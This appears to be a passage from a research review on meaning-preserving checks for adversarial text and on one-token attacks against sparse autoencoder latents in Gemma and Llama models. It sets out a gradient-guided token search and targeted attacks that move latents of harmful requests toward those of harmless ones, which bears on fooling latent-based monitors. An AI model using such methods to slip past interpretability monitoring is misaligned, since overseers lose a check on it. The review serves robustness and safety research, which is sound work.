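A language model can also judge whether two texts mean the same. The prompt in *FactCorrector* (2026) tells the judge to compare meaning rather than wording and to answer no if critical information has been added or removed. Its five worked examples are inconsistent. They treat leaving out "red" from "She bought a red car yesterday" as a change of meaning, but accept "A cat is lying on a mat" for "The cat is sleeping on the mat", which leaves out that the cat is asleep.

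*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives the most detailed error rates. Klein studied concept probes, simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal activations whether a text has some property, such as negative sentiment. Klein needed edits that changed one property but not another, and used two language models to judge whether each edit met this requirement. To test the judges, Klein took edits to Amazon reviews that both had accepted and planted an error in each. The table shows the share that the judges still accepted, as a range over two sets of 50 edits for each kind of error.

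| Planted error | Qwen3.8-27B | gpt-oss-120b | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion reversed | 8–16% | 12–14% | 6–8% |
| Opinion clearly stronger or weaker | 18% | 58–68% | 16–18% |
| Words swapped, repeated and dropped | 12–16% | 26–32% | 10% |
| Minor fact changed | 76–96% | 88–90% | 70–88% |
| None | 88–98% | 92–98% | 86–92% |

Judges caught most reversals and did much better than the cosine check that Frias audited, though the two studies used different texts. Klein's rules deliberately allowed minor changes of fact, because such changes don't affect a review's sentiment. A test of latents needs stricter rules, since some latents may respond specifically to a new name or number.

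Judges also reject sound edits. When edits only swapped neutral words for synonyms, gpt-oss-120b accepted 88% to 97% of them, depending on the dataset. The Qwen judges accepted only 44% to 72%, and often rejected edits for making the text less fluent. On restaurant reviews with human labels, the two judges together rejected 84% of the edits that had failed and half of those that had worked. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) also found a small Qwen judge stricter than a large one on less obvious rewordings. A strict judge might reject a pair such as "the early Polish state" and "Poland", which that paper treats as the same answer.

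Other recent papers report better results. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a filter that combined language-model judges with an entailment model agreed with human annotators on 92.4% to 98.0% of about 1,250 paraphrase pairs. In *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with people in 94% of cases and found only five changes of meaning in 2,400 altered questions.

When nearly every pair is sound, even a judge that accepts everything will reach high agreement with people. If GPT-5 was as lenient on the cases people checked as on the 2,400, most of the 6% disagreement must have been changes that people noticed and GPT-5 missed. Klein's planted errors avoid this problem because every pair contains a known fault.

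### Searching for the check's mistakes

All these error rates describe pairs that nobody chose in order to fool the check. An attack examines many candidates and keeps the one that changes the target most. Suppose that a check wrongly accepts a share a of the candidates that change the meaning, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of B such candidates gets through is

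1 − (1 − a)^B

The chance that at least one of 50 bad candidates passes is about 95% when a is 6%, the lowest rate for reversed opinions in the table. The check's mistakes are not independent, so the real figure will differ. The attacker is also likely to prefer the candidates that pass wrongly, because a real change of meaning tends to move the latents further than a synonym does. A check with a low error rate on ordinary paraphrases can therefore let through a much higher share of bad texts in an attack.

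A check can also fail if it makes the same mistakes as the model under attack. Language models, for example, still handle negation unreliably. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), models that had answered a question correctly changed their answer in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases when the question was negated. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation appeared as a prefix or as the word "not".

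If the judge and the target both fail to detect an added "not", the judge accepts the negated text, the latents hardly change, and the experimenter records the explanation as stable even though the SAE missed a reversal of meaning. Both may also be too sensitive to the same harmless rewording, in which case the judge rejects text that would have shown the latents to be unstable.

Choosing a judge from another model family should reduce this risk but may not remove it. Jin and colleagues tested three entailment models of different designs on altered SNLI sentences that had fooled one of the other models. Accuracy was only 49% to 68%, compared with 84% to 89% on unaltered text.

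## Do people agree that the altered texts mean the same?

Automatic checks make mistakes that attacks tend to exploit, so people have to read a sample of the altered texts. An altered text is a valid example if careful readers would judge that it keeps the original meaning. Researchers who proposed attacks on classifiers usually had a few people rate some of the results, and the ratings were high. The ratings were much lower when other researchers asked more people more pointed questions.

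### How judges rated TextFooler and GeneticAttack

Morris and colleagues studied TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018. Both take replacement words from counter-fitted word vectors, but GeneticAttack keeps a set of altered texts and repeatedly recombines the most promising ones. TextFooler attacked BERT on film reviews (the IMDB and MR datasets) and Yelp reviews, while GeneticAttack attacked an LSTM, an older type of network, on IMDB.

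For each attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues randomly sampled 100 altered texts that had fooled the classifier. Ten paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each altered text beside its original, with the differing characters highlighted. They rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Morris and colleagues proposed a pass mark of 4, which corresponds to "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals". It also changed a "hardly memorable" film to a "just memorable" one, which switched BERT's classification from negative to positive. This counts as a successful attack, although a human reader might have changed their classification too.

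In a separate task, workers saw a shuffled mix of original and altered MR sentences and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They flagged 57% of the altered sentences and 19% of the originals.

### What stricter constraints did to the success rate

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which searches in the same way as TextFooler but under tighter constraints. They asked workers whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to raise the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9. With that limit, they ran the attack at five sentence-similarity thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99 and had workers rate 100 texts from each. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning. TFAdjusted measures sentence similarity with a BERT-based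 encoder and TextFooler uses a different one, so their sentence thresholds are not directly comparable. TFAdjusted also rejects any change that adds a grammatical error LanguageTool can detect.

The table shows the results against BERT. Morris and colleagues collected no ratings for the two entailment datasets, SNLI and MNLI.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
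|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Morris and colleagues chose the thresholds to produce ratings near 4, so those ratings are expected. The fall in the success rate matters more, because it shows that most of TextFooler's successes had depended on changes that the stricter attack could not make. BERT still had some real weaknesses. For example, replacing "film" with "films" in a review that began "Skip the film" changed its classification from negative to positive.

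Morris and colleagues removed the constraints one at a time to see which mattered most. Without the word threshold, the attack success rate rose to between 53% and 87%, depending on the dataset. Without the sentence threshold, it rose to between 23% and 45%. Removing the grammar check added less than two percentage points. Judges did not rate the texts produced with a constraint removed, so these results show which constraint blocked the most attacks but not which one best tracks meaning.

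Separating constraints from search also settled an earlier comparison. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for GeneticAttack, but TextFooler accepted replacement words with a similarity of 0.5, while GeneticAttack required 0.75. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on MR under identical constraints, GeneticAttack's succeeded more often, though it needed more than 40 times as many queries. It succeeded on 95.0% of texts against 91.1% under TextFooler's constraints, and on 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. Changing the search method moved the success rate by at most four points, while changing the constraints moved it by about 80.

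### Rating one substitution at a time

A strict threshold excludes some valid texts along with the invalid ones, so TFAdjusted's success rates don't show how often a valid attack exists. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) make this criticism in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, because they found that workers accepted some substitutions with lower similarity scores. They tried instead to estimate what share of successful attacks were valid.

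They ran the attacks TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE against BERT on AG News items and Yelp reviews. PWWS takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and applies no further constraint. BERT-Attack and BAE use a language model to propose replacements that fit the context. BAE requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, while BERT-Attack requires only 0.2.

Workers rated 100 substitutions from each attack as word pairs without context, and another 100 inside a short fragment of the text with the changed word highlighted. They used a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree" that the change preserves the meaning.

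| Attack | Average, word pair alone | Average, in context | Share above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS did nearly as well as TextFooler on word pairs shown without context but much worse in context, which suggests that its synonyms often matched the wrong sense of the original word. BAE had the strictest sentence-similarity threshold and the lowest ratings. Hauser and colleagues conclude that a high sentence-similarity score doesn't guarantee the same meaning, and that a word can fit the context without meaning the same as the original.

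Most attacks change several words. Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every substitution in it is acceptable, and they estimate the valid share as

Σ p(i) × qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and q is the share of substitutions that judges accept. With TextFooler's q of 0.24, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 6% if it changes two, and 1% if it changes three. The estimated share of all successful attacks that are valid was about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. The paper's headline claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning comes from these estimates.

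Nobody counted those invalid texts directly, and the formula assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this but think the estimate more likely overstates the valid share than understates it, because several acceptable changes in one sentence may together shift its meaning. The estimate could also be too low, since some texts may contain many words with good synonyms and others hardly any, so that acceptable substitutions cluster. In the extreme case, where each text's substitutions are either all acceptable or all unacceptable regardless of their number, only 24% of TextFooler's successes would be valid.

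Another of their results doesn't depend on human ratings. The TextFooler code they used compared each new version of a text with the previous one, as in the published pseudocode. When they changed it to compare every version with the original, keeping the same similarity thresholds, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Raising the thresholds to 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences reduced it further, to 7.5% on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp.

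### The same sentiment but a different meaning

The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), showed 378 people more than 3,000 original and altered texts of up to 50 words. The altered texts came from nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. Each participant first read five altered and five original texts, one at a time and in random order, labelled each as positive or negative, and said whether a computer had altered it. Later they saw four other altered texts beside their originals and judged whether the meaning was the same, answering no (1), somehow (2), almost (3) or yes (4).

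| Attack | Sentiment labelled correctly | Judged computer-altered | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
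| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Original texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that participants put 28% of the altered texts in the wrong category. Participants also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the alterations probably account for about 17 percentage points of the 28%. Labels for texts altered by BAE and CLARE were little better than chance. For four attacks, including TextFooler, the error rate did not differ significantly from that for the originals.

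A text can keep its sentiment but lose much of its meaning. Participants labelled 87% of the Kuleshov attack's texts correctly but gave them an average meaning rating of 2.09, close to "somehow". This helps explain how TextFooler can look mostly valid here but almost entirely invalid in the estimate by Hauser and colleagues, who required every substitution to preserve meaning. If people still read an awkward review as positive and the classifier labels it negative, the classifier is wrong, even if the review is not a faithful paraphrase. The title *BERT is Robust!* is therefore too strong if altered texts only have to keep their sentiment. Latents may respond to much more than sentiment, so a test of latents needs the stricter standard of preserved meaning.

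As more words were changed, participants found the texts less clear, thought they preserved less of the original meaning and more often suspected tampering. The number of changed words had no detectable effect on whether participants labelled the sentiment correctly, perhaps because changing a single word can reverse the sentiment, and changing many doesn't always affect it.

Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts with different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words. Attacks usually change less than that, so the average rating of 2.11 may understate how well their typical output preserves meaning. FGA and IGA change at most 20% of the words by design, which may explain why they received the two highest meaning ratings.

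### Why attack papers report higher ratings

Dyrmishi and colleagues also checked the use of human judges in 15 papers that introduced attacks. Three papers used none, and two did not report how many they used. Eight used between two and six judges, one used 20, and one used 297.

The ratings in such papers are high. Jin and colleagues had two judges call each TextFooler output similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original, and scored these answers 1, 0.5 and 0. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) had three judges score how well each altered text kept the meaning, on the same scale. Their attack used the same source of synonyms as PWWS. Liu and colleagues had three volunteers rate similarity from 0 to 1 for an attack that, like CLARE, fills gaps with a language model.

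The table compares these scores with those from the later studies, all converted to a 0 to 1 scale. The conversion assumes that the answers on each original scale are evenly spaced, so small differences mean little.

| Study | Attack and text | Judges per text | Rescaled rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | TextFooler, MR | 2 | 0.91 |
| Morris and colleagues | TextFooler, MR | 10 | 0.59 |
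| Hauser and colleagues | TextFooler, single substitutions in context | 5 | 0.41 |
| Maheshwary and colleagues | PWWS synonyms, IMDB | 3 | 0.92 |
| Hauser and colleagues | PWWS, single substitutions in context | 5 | 0.28 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gap-filling, AG News | 3 | 0.86 |

Morris and colleagues blame the wording of the question put to raters. Mechanical Turk has a ready-made form on which workers rate the similarity of two sentences from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". Two sentences that share nearly all their words are similar in the ordinary sense, even if they have opposite meanings. A judge could reasonably call "Colgate to cut workforce" and "Colgate to expand workforce" similar headlines, since both announce a change in the same company's staff, but would hardly agree that replacing one verb with the other preserved the meaning.

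The wording can't be the whole explanation, because Maheshwary and colleagues asked about retained meaning and still obtained 0.92. Hauser and colleagues also suspect that judges who receive two long documents with a few different words don't bother to look for the differences, and they recommend showing the changed passages. IMDB reviews average 215 words, and the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues changed 7.5% of the words when it used PWWS synonyms against BERT, so a judge would have had to find about 16 changed words per review. Both explanations are plausible, but the studies also differ in texts, target models and judges. A proper test would ask comparable judges both questions about the same texts, with and without highlighting.

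High similarity ratings also don't rule out an important change. Liu and colleagues' volunteers gave the altered news items a similarity of 0.86 but assigned the correct topic in only 77% of cases. Some of the mismatches may have occurred because an item fit two topics, but we can't tell how many without the volunteers' accuracy on the original items.

### How to run a human check

The experimenter should ask people to judge a random sample of texts from successful attacks. High agreement between people and filters on ordinary paraphrases, as in *Same Question, Different Answers* and *Brittlebench*, is little evidence about the texts an attack selects. If the sample deliberately includes extra texts with many changes, the experimenter should weight the results to match the attack's usual output.

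Judges should see the original and altered texts together, in random order and with the changes highlighted, and say whether the changes preserve the meaning. They should judge whether a text has been tampered with, or which category it belongs to, in a separate stage with unpaired texts, because seeing the original would reveal the answer. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran that stage first and used different texts for the paired comparison.

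Some of the pairs shown to workers should have known answers. In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers added a note explaining the difference between fitting the same sentence and meaning the same thing, and they scattered test pairs through the task. For example, "sofa" and "couch" should pass, while "help" and "hindrance" should fail. They rejected workers who gave strange answers to these pairs or finished five text comparisons in less than a minute. The equivalent for whole sentences would be a few careful paraphrases and a few sentences with a reversed meaning or a changed number.

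Unaltered texts give a baseline for how often judges suspect tampering or disagree with the official label. Dyrmishi and colleagues found a 28% error rate on altered texts, which can be interpreted only by comparison with the 11% rate on originals.

The number of judges matters because people rate the same text differently. Suppose ratings of a text on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, and a very large panel would give it an average of 3.3. Two judges would average 4 or more about 20% of the time, while ten judges would do so about 3% of the time. Two or three judges per text can still estimate the average over many texts, but they can't reliably decide which individual texts are valid.

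Even ten judges may agree only loosely. In the study by Morris and colleagues, an average of 5.09 out of ten judges chose the most popular answer for each text, compared with about 3.8 if they had picked among the five answers at random. The average rose to 5.6 for texts produced at the 0.98 threshold. Results can also depend on who the judges are. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, native speakers rated meaning as less well preserved than people with limited working English did.

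The experimenter should set the pass mark before collecting any ratings, because the result can depend on it. When Hauser and colleagues raised their mark from 5 to 6 on the seven-point scale, the share of TextFooler's substitutions that passed in context fell from 24% to 12%. The mark should also apply to each text separately, since the average could be 4 when half the texts score 5 and half score 3. Sample size also limits precision. If 24 of 100 texts pass, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 17% to 33%.

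The rate of valid successes is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of successes that judges accept. For TextFooler on AG News, using figures from Hauser and colleagues, this is 85% × 4%, or about 3% of attempts. This is a minimum, because TextFooler stops at the first word whose replacement fools the classifier, and a search that continued after an invalid success might have found a valid one.

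## What happens to latents when any one token may be replaced?

The main attacks by Li and colleagues (EACL, March 2026) have a one-token budget and no meaning constraint, so their results show how latents behave when only the budget limits the attacker. An earlier version, *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025), used some different budgets and gives more detailed figures.

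### Models, texts and reading point

Li and colleagues attacked five SAEs on three language models. Two are for Gemma 2 2B (about 16,000 and 65,000 latents), two for Gemma 2 9B (16,000 and 131,000) and one for Llama 3 8B (131,000). The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU and the Llama SAE uses TopK. The main results come from a layer past the middle of each model, such as layer 30 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B.

Each pair of texts consists of an original x, which the attacker alters, and an unrelated text y, which serves as a target in some tests.

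| Dataset | Original x | Unrelated text y | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | 10–20 |
| AG News | Business headlines | Sports headlines | 5–10 |
| SST-2 | Positive film-review sentences | Negative film-review sentences | 10–20 |
| Art & Science | Sentences about art and the humanities | Sentences about science and technology | 20–30 |

For each combination of dataset, model and SAE, Li and colleagues selected 200 pairs of texts whose latents overlapped by less than 30% before the attack, or less than 35% for Gemma 2 2B. This ensures that the SAE already represents the two texts differently. It also means that different SAEs were tested on different pairs, so small differences between their results may come from the texts.

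Li and colleagues added the words "The previous sentence is about" after every text and any token appended to it, then read the latents at the last token, "about". They chose this prompt because a model's activation at a token reflects both the meaning of the text so far and the model's prediction of the next token, which here should name the topic. Because the latents are read only at "about", a changed token affects them only through what the model carries forward to that position. The prompt may explain some of the overlap between unrelated texts, since any latent that responds to the prompt itself will be active for both.

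### Four goals and two measures

An attack can be untargeted, which means that any change in the latents will do, or targeted, which means that the latents must move towards those of y. It can also aim at the whole active set or at one latent. This gives four goals:

| | Whole active set | One latent |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Share as few latents as possible with x | Switch off one of the latents most active on x, or switch on one of the least active |
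| Targeted | Share as many latents as possible with y | Switch on a latent that is active on y but not on x, or switch off one that is active on x but not on y |

The measure for the whole set is the concept overlap ratio. Suppose k is 5 and the most active latents are 3, 8, 21, 40 and 55 on the original text and 3, 8, 17, 62 and 90 on the altered text. The two lists share latents 3 and 8, so the ratio is 2/5, or 0.4, and the distance d is 0.6.

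Li and colleagues set k to the number of latents active on y, which with JumpReLU varies from text to text. If 80 latents are active on y and 120 on x, the ratio covers only the 80 strongest for x, and a latent that drops from 80th to 81st place counts as lost even though it is still active. The ratio also gives the strongest latent the same weight as the weakest of the k.

Li and colleagues measure whether a single latent changed from active to inactive or the reverse. They chose five latents for each of these tests and report the attack success rate.

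### How the search picks a token

The overlap ratio moves in steps of 1/k, so a slight shift in the encoder's scores usually leaves it unchanged. It therefore has no useful gradient to show which small changes would improve it. Li and colleagues instead use a smoother measure to find candidate tokens, then use the overlap ratio to choose among them. The search at one position in the text runs as follows.

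1. Take the encoder's scores before φ sets most of them to zero, and compute the cosine similarity between the scores for the current text and those for x (untargeted) or y (targeted).
2. Use the gradient of this similarity to estimate the effect of every token in the vocabulary, and shortlist the 300 most promising.
3. Draw 200 candidates at random from the shortlist, insert each one and run the model and the SAE on the result.
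4. Compute the overlap ratio for each candidate, and keep the best one if it improves on the current text.
5. Repeat for 30 rounds in targeted attacks on the whole set and for 10 rounds in untargeted ones.

In untargeted replacement attacks, the first shortlist is close to arbitrary. The search starts from the original text, whose similarity to itself is 1, the maximum, so the gradient there is zero. The gradient becomes informative only after the first swap.

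Attacks on a single latent run for 10 rounds with 100 candidates each and select candidates by the latent's rank among all latents. Rank is more useful here than whether the latent is on or off, because a latent that climbs from 9,000th to 500th place is closer to becoming active even though it is still off.

Even the longest search tests at most 6,000 candidates per position, or about 2% of Gemma 2's vocabulary. The published results are averages over the n + 1 trials for each text.

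### How far the latents moved

Li and colleagues give their main results for AdvBench and the larger SAE on Gemma 2 9B, and report similar trends elsewhere. Untargeted attacks reduced the overlap with the original text to roughly 20–30%. Targeted attacks nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. Attacks on single latents could manipulate over 60% of those selected, and about 90% when the aim was to switch a latent off.

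Attacks that tried to switch on the latents least active on the original text always failed. Li and colleagues think most of these latents are dead, meaning they never activate on any input. If so, these failures don't show how stable working latents are.

The targeted AdvBench attacks matter for monitoring because they moved the latents of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. However, the attacked requests still failed to activate many of the latents that were active on the harmless text. In one example, the attack raised the overlap between a request for help with insider trading and a question about analog watches from 28.7% to 57.9%. Li and colleagues did not build a filter on the latents, so it is unknown whether this much overlap would be enough to get past one.

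### Replaced and appended tokens in the first version

In the first version, Li and colleagues reported separate results for replacing and appending tokens. They tested the 131,000-latent SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B with 100 pairs of Art & Science sentences and 300 pairs of AG News headlines, and chose ten latents per test instead of five. The budget was one token, except that targeted attacks on the whole active set could append three tokens to an Art & Science sentence.

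The table shows the Art & Science results. The first version gives targeted results as relative changes. The table converts these to overlap using the starting values reported for the same layers.

| | Llama, appended | Llama, replaced | Gemma, appended | Gemma, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap left with x | 11% | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Overlap with y, before and after | 32% → 57% | 32% → 42% | 30% → 51% | 30% → 40% |
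| Targeted: latents switched on | 56% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Targeted: latents switched off | 91% | 86% | 82% | 85% |
| Untargeted: strongest latents switched off | 23% | 34% | 31% | 33% |
| Untargeted: weakest latents switched on | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Success rates of about 60% and 90% appear only in the targeted tests. For those tests, Li and colleagues chose latents that were active on one text of the pair and inactive on the other, so at least one ordinary text was known to flip each latent. When the attack targeted the latents most active on the original, whatever their state on y, it switched off only about a quarter to a third. Li and colleagues suggest that some of these latents are active on almost every text. The added prompt makes this more likely, since a latent that responds strongly to "The previous sentence is about" would rank among the most active every time.

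The strongest latents are therefore more robust than one would expect from an overlap of 11–20%. They can still drop out of the top ranks while remaining active. In an example from the published version, only two of the five strongest latents on the original text were still in the top five after the attack.

Appending was more effective than replacing against the whole active set. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to position, since later tokens probably have more influence on the activation at the end of the prompt. The three-token budget does not fully explain the difference, because appending also did better on AG News, where every attack had one token. There, appending raised the overlap with y by 56–65% of its starting value, compared with 25–26% for replacing.

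These replacement figures are hard to reconcile with the published version, which reports a near-doubling in an average made up mostly of replacements. The published version used only pairs with low initial overlap, which leaves more room for a rise, but Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. "Nearly doubled" may describe the more favourable cases.

Shorter texts did not lose more latents. After one replacement, the headlines kept 22–26% of their overlap with the original, and the longer Art & Science sentences kept 15–20%. This is evidence against the idea that a one-token budget always affects short texts more, but it doesn't show that length is irrelevant, because the datasets also differ in style and subject.

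Results also varied with the layer when Li and colleagues attacked Gemma 2 9B by appending tokens. Untargeted attacks were more effective at layer 40, where they left 6% overlap with the original, compared with 22% at layer 10. Targeted attacks reached less overlap with y at layer 40 (39%) than at layer 10 (65%), though they also started from much less (16%, compared with 47%). Li and colleagues suggest that later layers hold more abstract and distributed representations, which a single token can disrupt more easily than it can steer.

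Much of the damage was specific to the attacked model. Altered texts cut the overlap to 11–20% on one model, but the overlap was still 55–59% when Li and colleagues gave the same texts to the other model.

### What the altered texts look like

Li and colleagues print examples of successful attacks. These come from the news headlines and film reviews:

| Goal | Original | Altered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
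| Towards "Legendary double for El Guerrouj" | Federated sales decline in August | Federated defenses decline in August | Overlap with y rises from 27.1% to 61.3% |
| Away from the original | Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views | Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views | Overlap with x falls to 23.8% |
| Towards "and the lesson, in the end, is nothing new" | a subtle and well-crafted (for the most part) chiller | a subtle and well-crafted atividade for the most part) chiller | Overlap with y rises from 29.2% to 67.3% |
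| Away from the original | blanchett 's performance confirms her power once again | blanchett 's performance confirms her power onceadaptiveStyles | Overlap with x falls to 18.3% |
| Switch a latent on | Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut | Google shares estate up 18 in trading debut | Rank rises from 9,715 to 9 |
| Switch a latent off | Update 1: Philippine Shares End Up 0.7 Percent | Update 1: Philippine Shares End Up 0.7 Explanation | Rank falls from 8 to 3,006 |

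The changes differ in how much meaning they remove. "UITableView" is a term from Apple's programming tools, and once it replaces "Depot" the headline no longer names a company, so a latent that tracks retail firms ought to switch off. The film reviews lose only an opening bracket in one case and "again" in the other. Most readers would skip the stray word and still understand the review, so losing four-fifths of the most active latents is harder to justify there. Even so, a code fragment is new content, and the latents that respond to it will push others out of the top k.

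Some targeted attacks seem to succeed by adding a word that belongs to the target's subject. El Guerrouj was a champion runner, and "defenses" is a common word in sports reports. In a clearer case from the first version, Li and colleagues moved a sentence about Islamic architecture towards one about autonomous vehicles by appending "UAV AMC algorithms" (UAV stands for unmanned aerial vehicle). An SAE that detected vehicles and algorithms in the altered sentence would be correct.

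Li and colleagues report no sentence-similarity score, entailment test or human rating for any of the altered texts. They argue that the meaning stays nearly the same based on the bi-Lipschitz assumption about edit distance and indirect evidence from the language model.

Li and colleagues' most persuasive examples involve latents with clear labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents. They measured each latent at the word it responds to, with no added prompt. One latent in Gemma 2 9B responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". The sentence that activates it most describes a man who was "stabbed several times" and later hurled a radio against a post. Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" switched the latent off at "hurled", although that word and the clause around it had not changed. Someone relying on the label would expect the latent to stay active. But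 Li and colleagues show only two such latents, both chosen because the attack succeeded, and give no success rate for this test.

### Did the model's own reading change?

If one odd token changes the language model's representation of what the text is about, the SAE latents may accurately reflect that change. To distinguish this from an SAE error, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe (a concept probe that uses a weighted sum of the entries of h) for each dataset and model. The probes classified whether a request is harmful, a headline concerns business, a review is positive or a sentence concerns art. Each probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. They then ran each probe on 600 altered texts. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in how often the probe missed the property.

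| Model | AdvBench | AG News | SST-2 | Art & Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The largest increase, 4.5 points, corresponds to 27 more misses in 600 texts. All three models had their largest increase on film reviews, perhaps because one word can reverse a text's sentiment more easily than it can change the topic. The probe results support the claim that one broad property of each text was still readable, which is narrower than Li and colleagues' conclusion that the attacks do not substantially alter the model's internal representations.

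Li and colleagues also looked at how the models completed "The previous sentence is about", and found that the completions rarely reflected the inserted token. In the first version, they had used such completions as summaries to set the budget, limiting the number of tokens so that the summary would usually stay on the same topic, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. The summary kept its topic in 95–100% of the sampled successful attacks with one replaced token, and in 93–94% of those with three appended tokens. The judge agreed with 98 of 100 human labels, but both the judge and the human labelers compared the model's summaries, not the altered texts.

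The judging criterion was also lenient, because two summaries only had to focus on the same main topic. The judge accepted "the artist, and the following is about the art" and "the artist's work, and the following text is about the artist's life" as a match. In one case the judge rejected, the attack had appended "differential geometryDegrees" to a sentence about a statue of a civil rights activist, and Gemma 2 9B then described the sentence as about the geometry of curves and surfaces. Since the model's interpretation had changed, the latents should have changed too.

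### Swapping in synonyms

The second control measures what happens to the latents when nobody is trying to disrupt them. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text, each with one token replaced by a synonym, and averaged the results.

| SAE | Overlap left with the original |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 latents | 73.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 latents | 70.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 71.5% |
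| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | 66.2% |

The synonym replacements turned none of the selected latents on or off. Li and colleagues still conclude that the active set as a whole is not robust even to ordinary rewording, because about 30% of it changed. They note that the best overlap with the unrelated text in the targeted attacks was only about 15 percentage points lower than the overlap with the original text after a synonym replacement. They also write that the results should not be taken as a verdict against SAEs, and suggest using the attacks to find and filter out unreliable latents.

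The 30% loss depends on the quality of the synonyms, which Li and colleagues do not report checking. Making 50 different versions of a 5- to 10-token headline would require 5 to 10 synonyms for every token, including names and words like "in". Some of the synonyms were probably poor and may have changed the meaning.

Li and colleagues ran the synonym test only in its untargeted form, so its absence of flips is best compared with the 23–34% of strongest latents that the first version's untargeted attacks switched off, not with the 60% or 90% from the targeted tests. Even these two untargeted results differ in more than whether meaning was preserved, because the attacks searched for the most damaging token while the synonym test took an average.

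## What happens to latents when the text is reworded or refined?

An attacker searches for the token that disrupts the latents most, but researchers have also tested latents with text changes that were not chosen to disrupt them. Some had a language model write new passages or paraphrases, and others added adjectives to a noun. These tests set no limit on edit distance, so their results depend on whether the new text keeps the property or meaning it is supposed to preserve.

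Several of them measure feature sensitivity, a term with two definitions. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define it as the probability that a latent activates on texts similar to its known activating examples. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* took the term from them and narrowed it to the probability that a latent active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. For latent i, this is

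Sᵢ = the average, over all texts x on which latent i is active, of P(latent i is active on x′)

where x′ is a random paraphrase of x. A latent that is active on every text scores 1 whatever it represents, so high sensitivity alone doesn't show that a latent tracks meaning.

### New passages that share a property

Earlier sensitivity tests mostly started from a latent's label and looked for passages that fit it. A latent that stays inactive on such a passage may be unreliable or badly labelled, so Tian and colleagues did not use labels.

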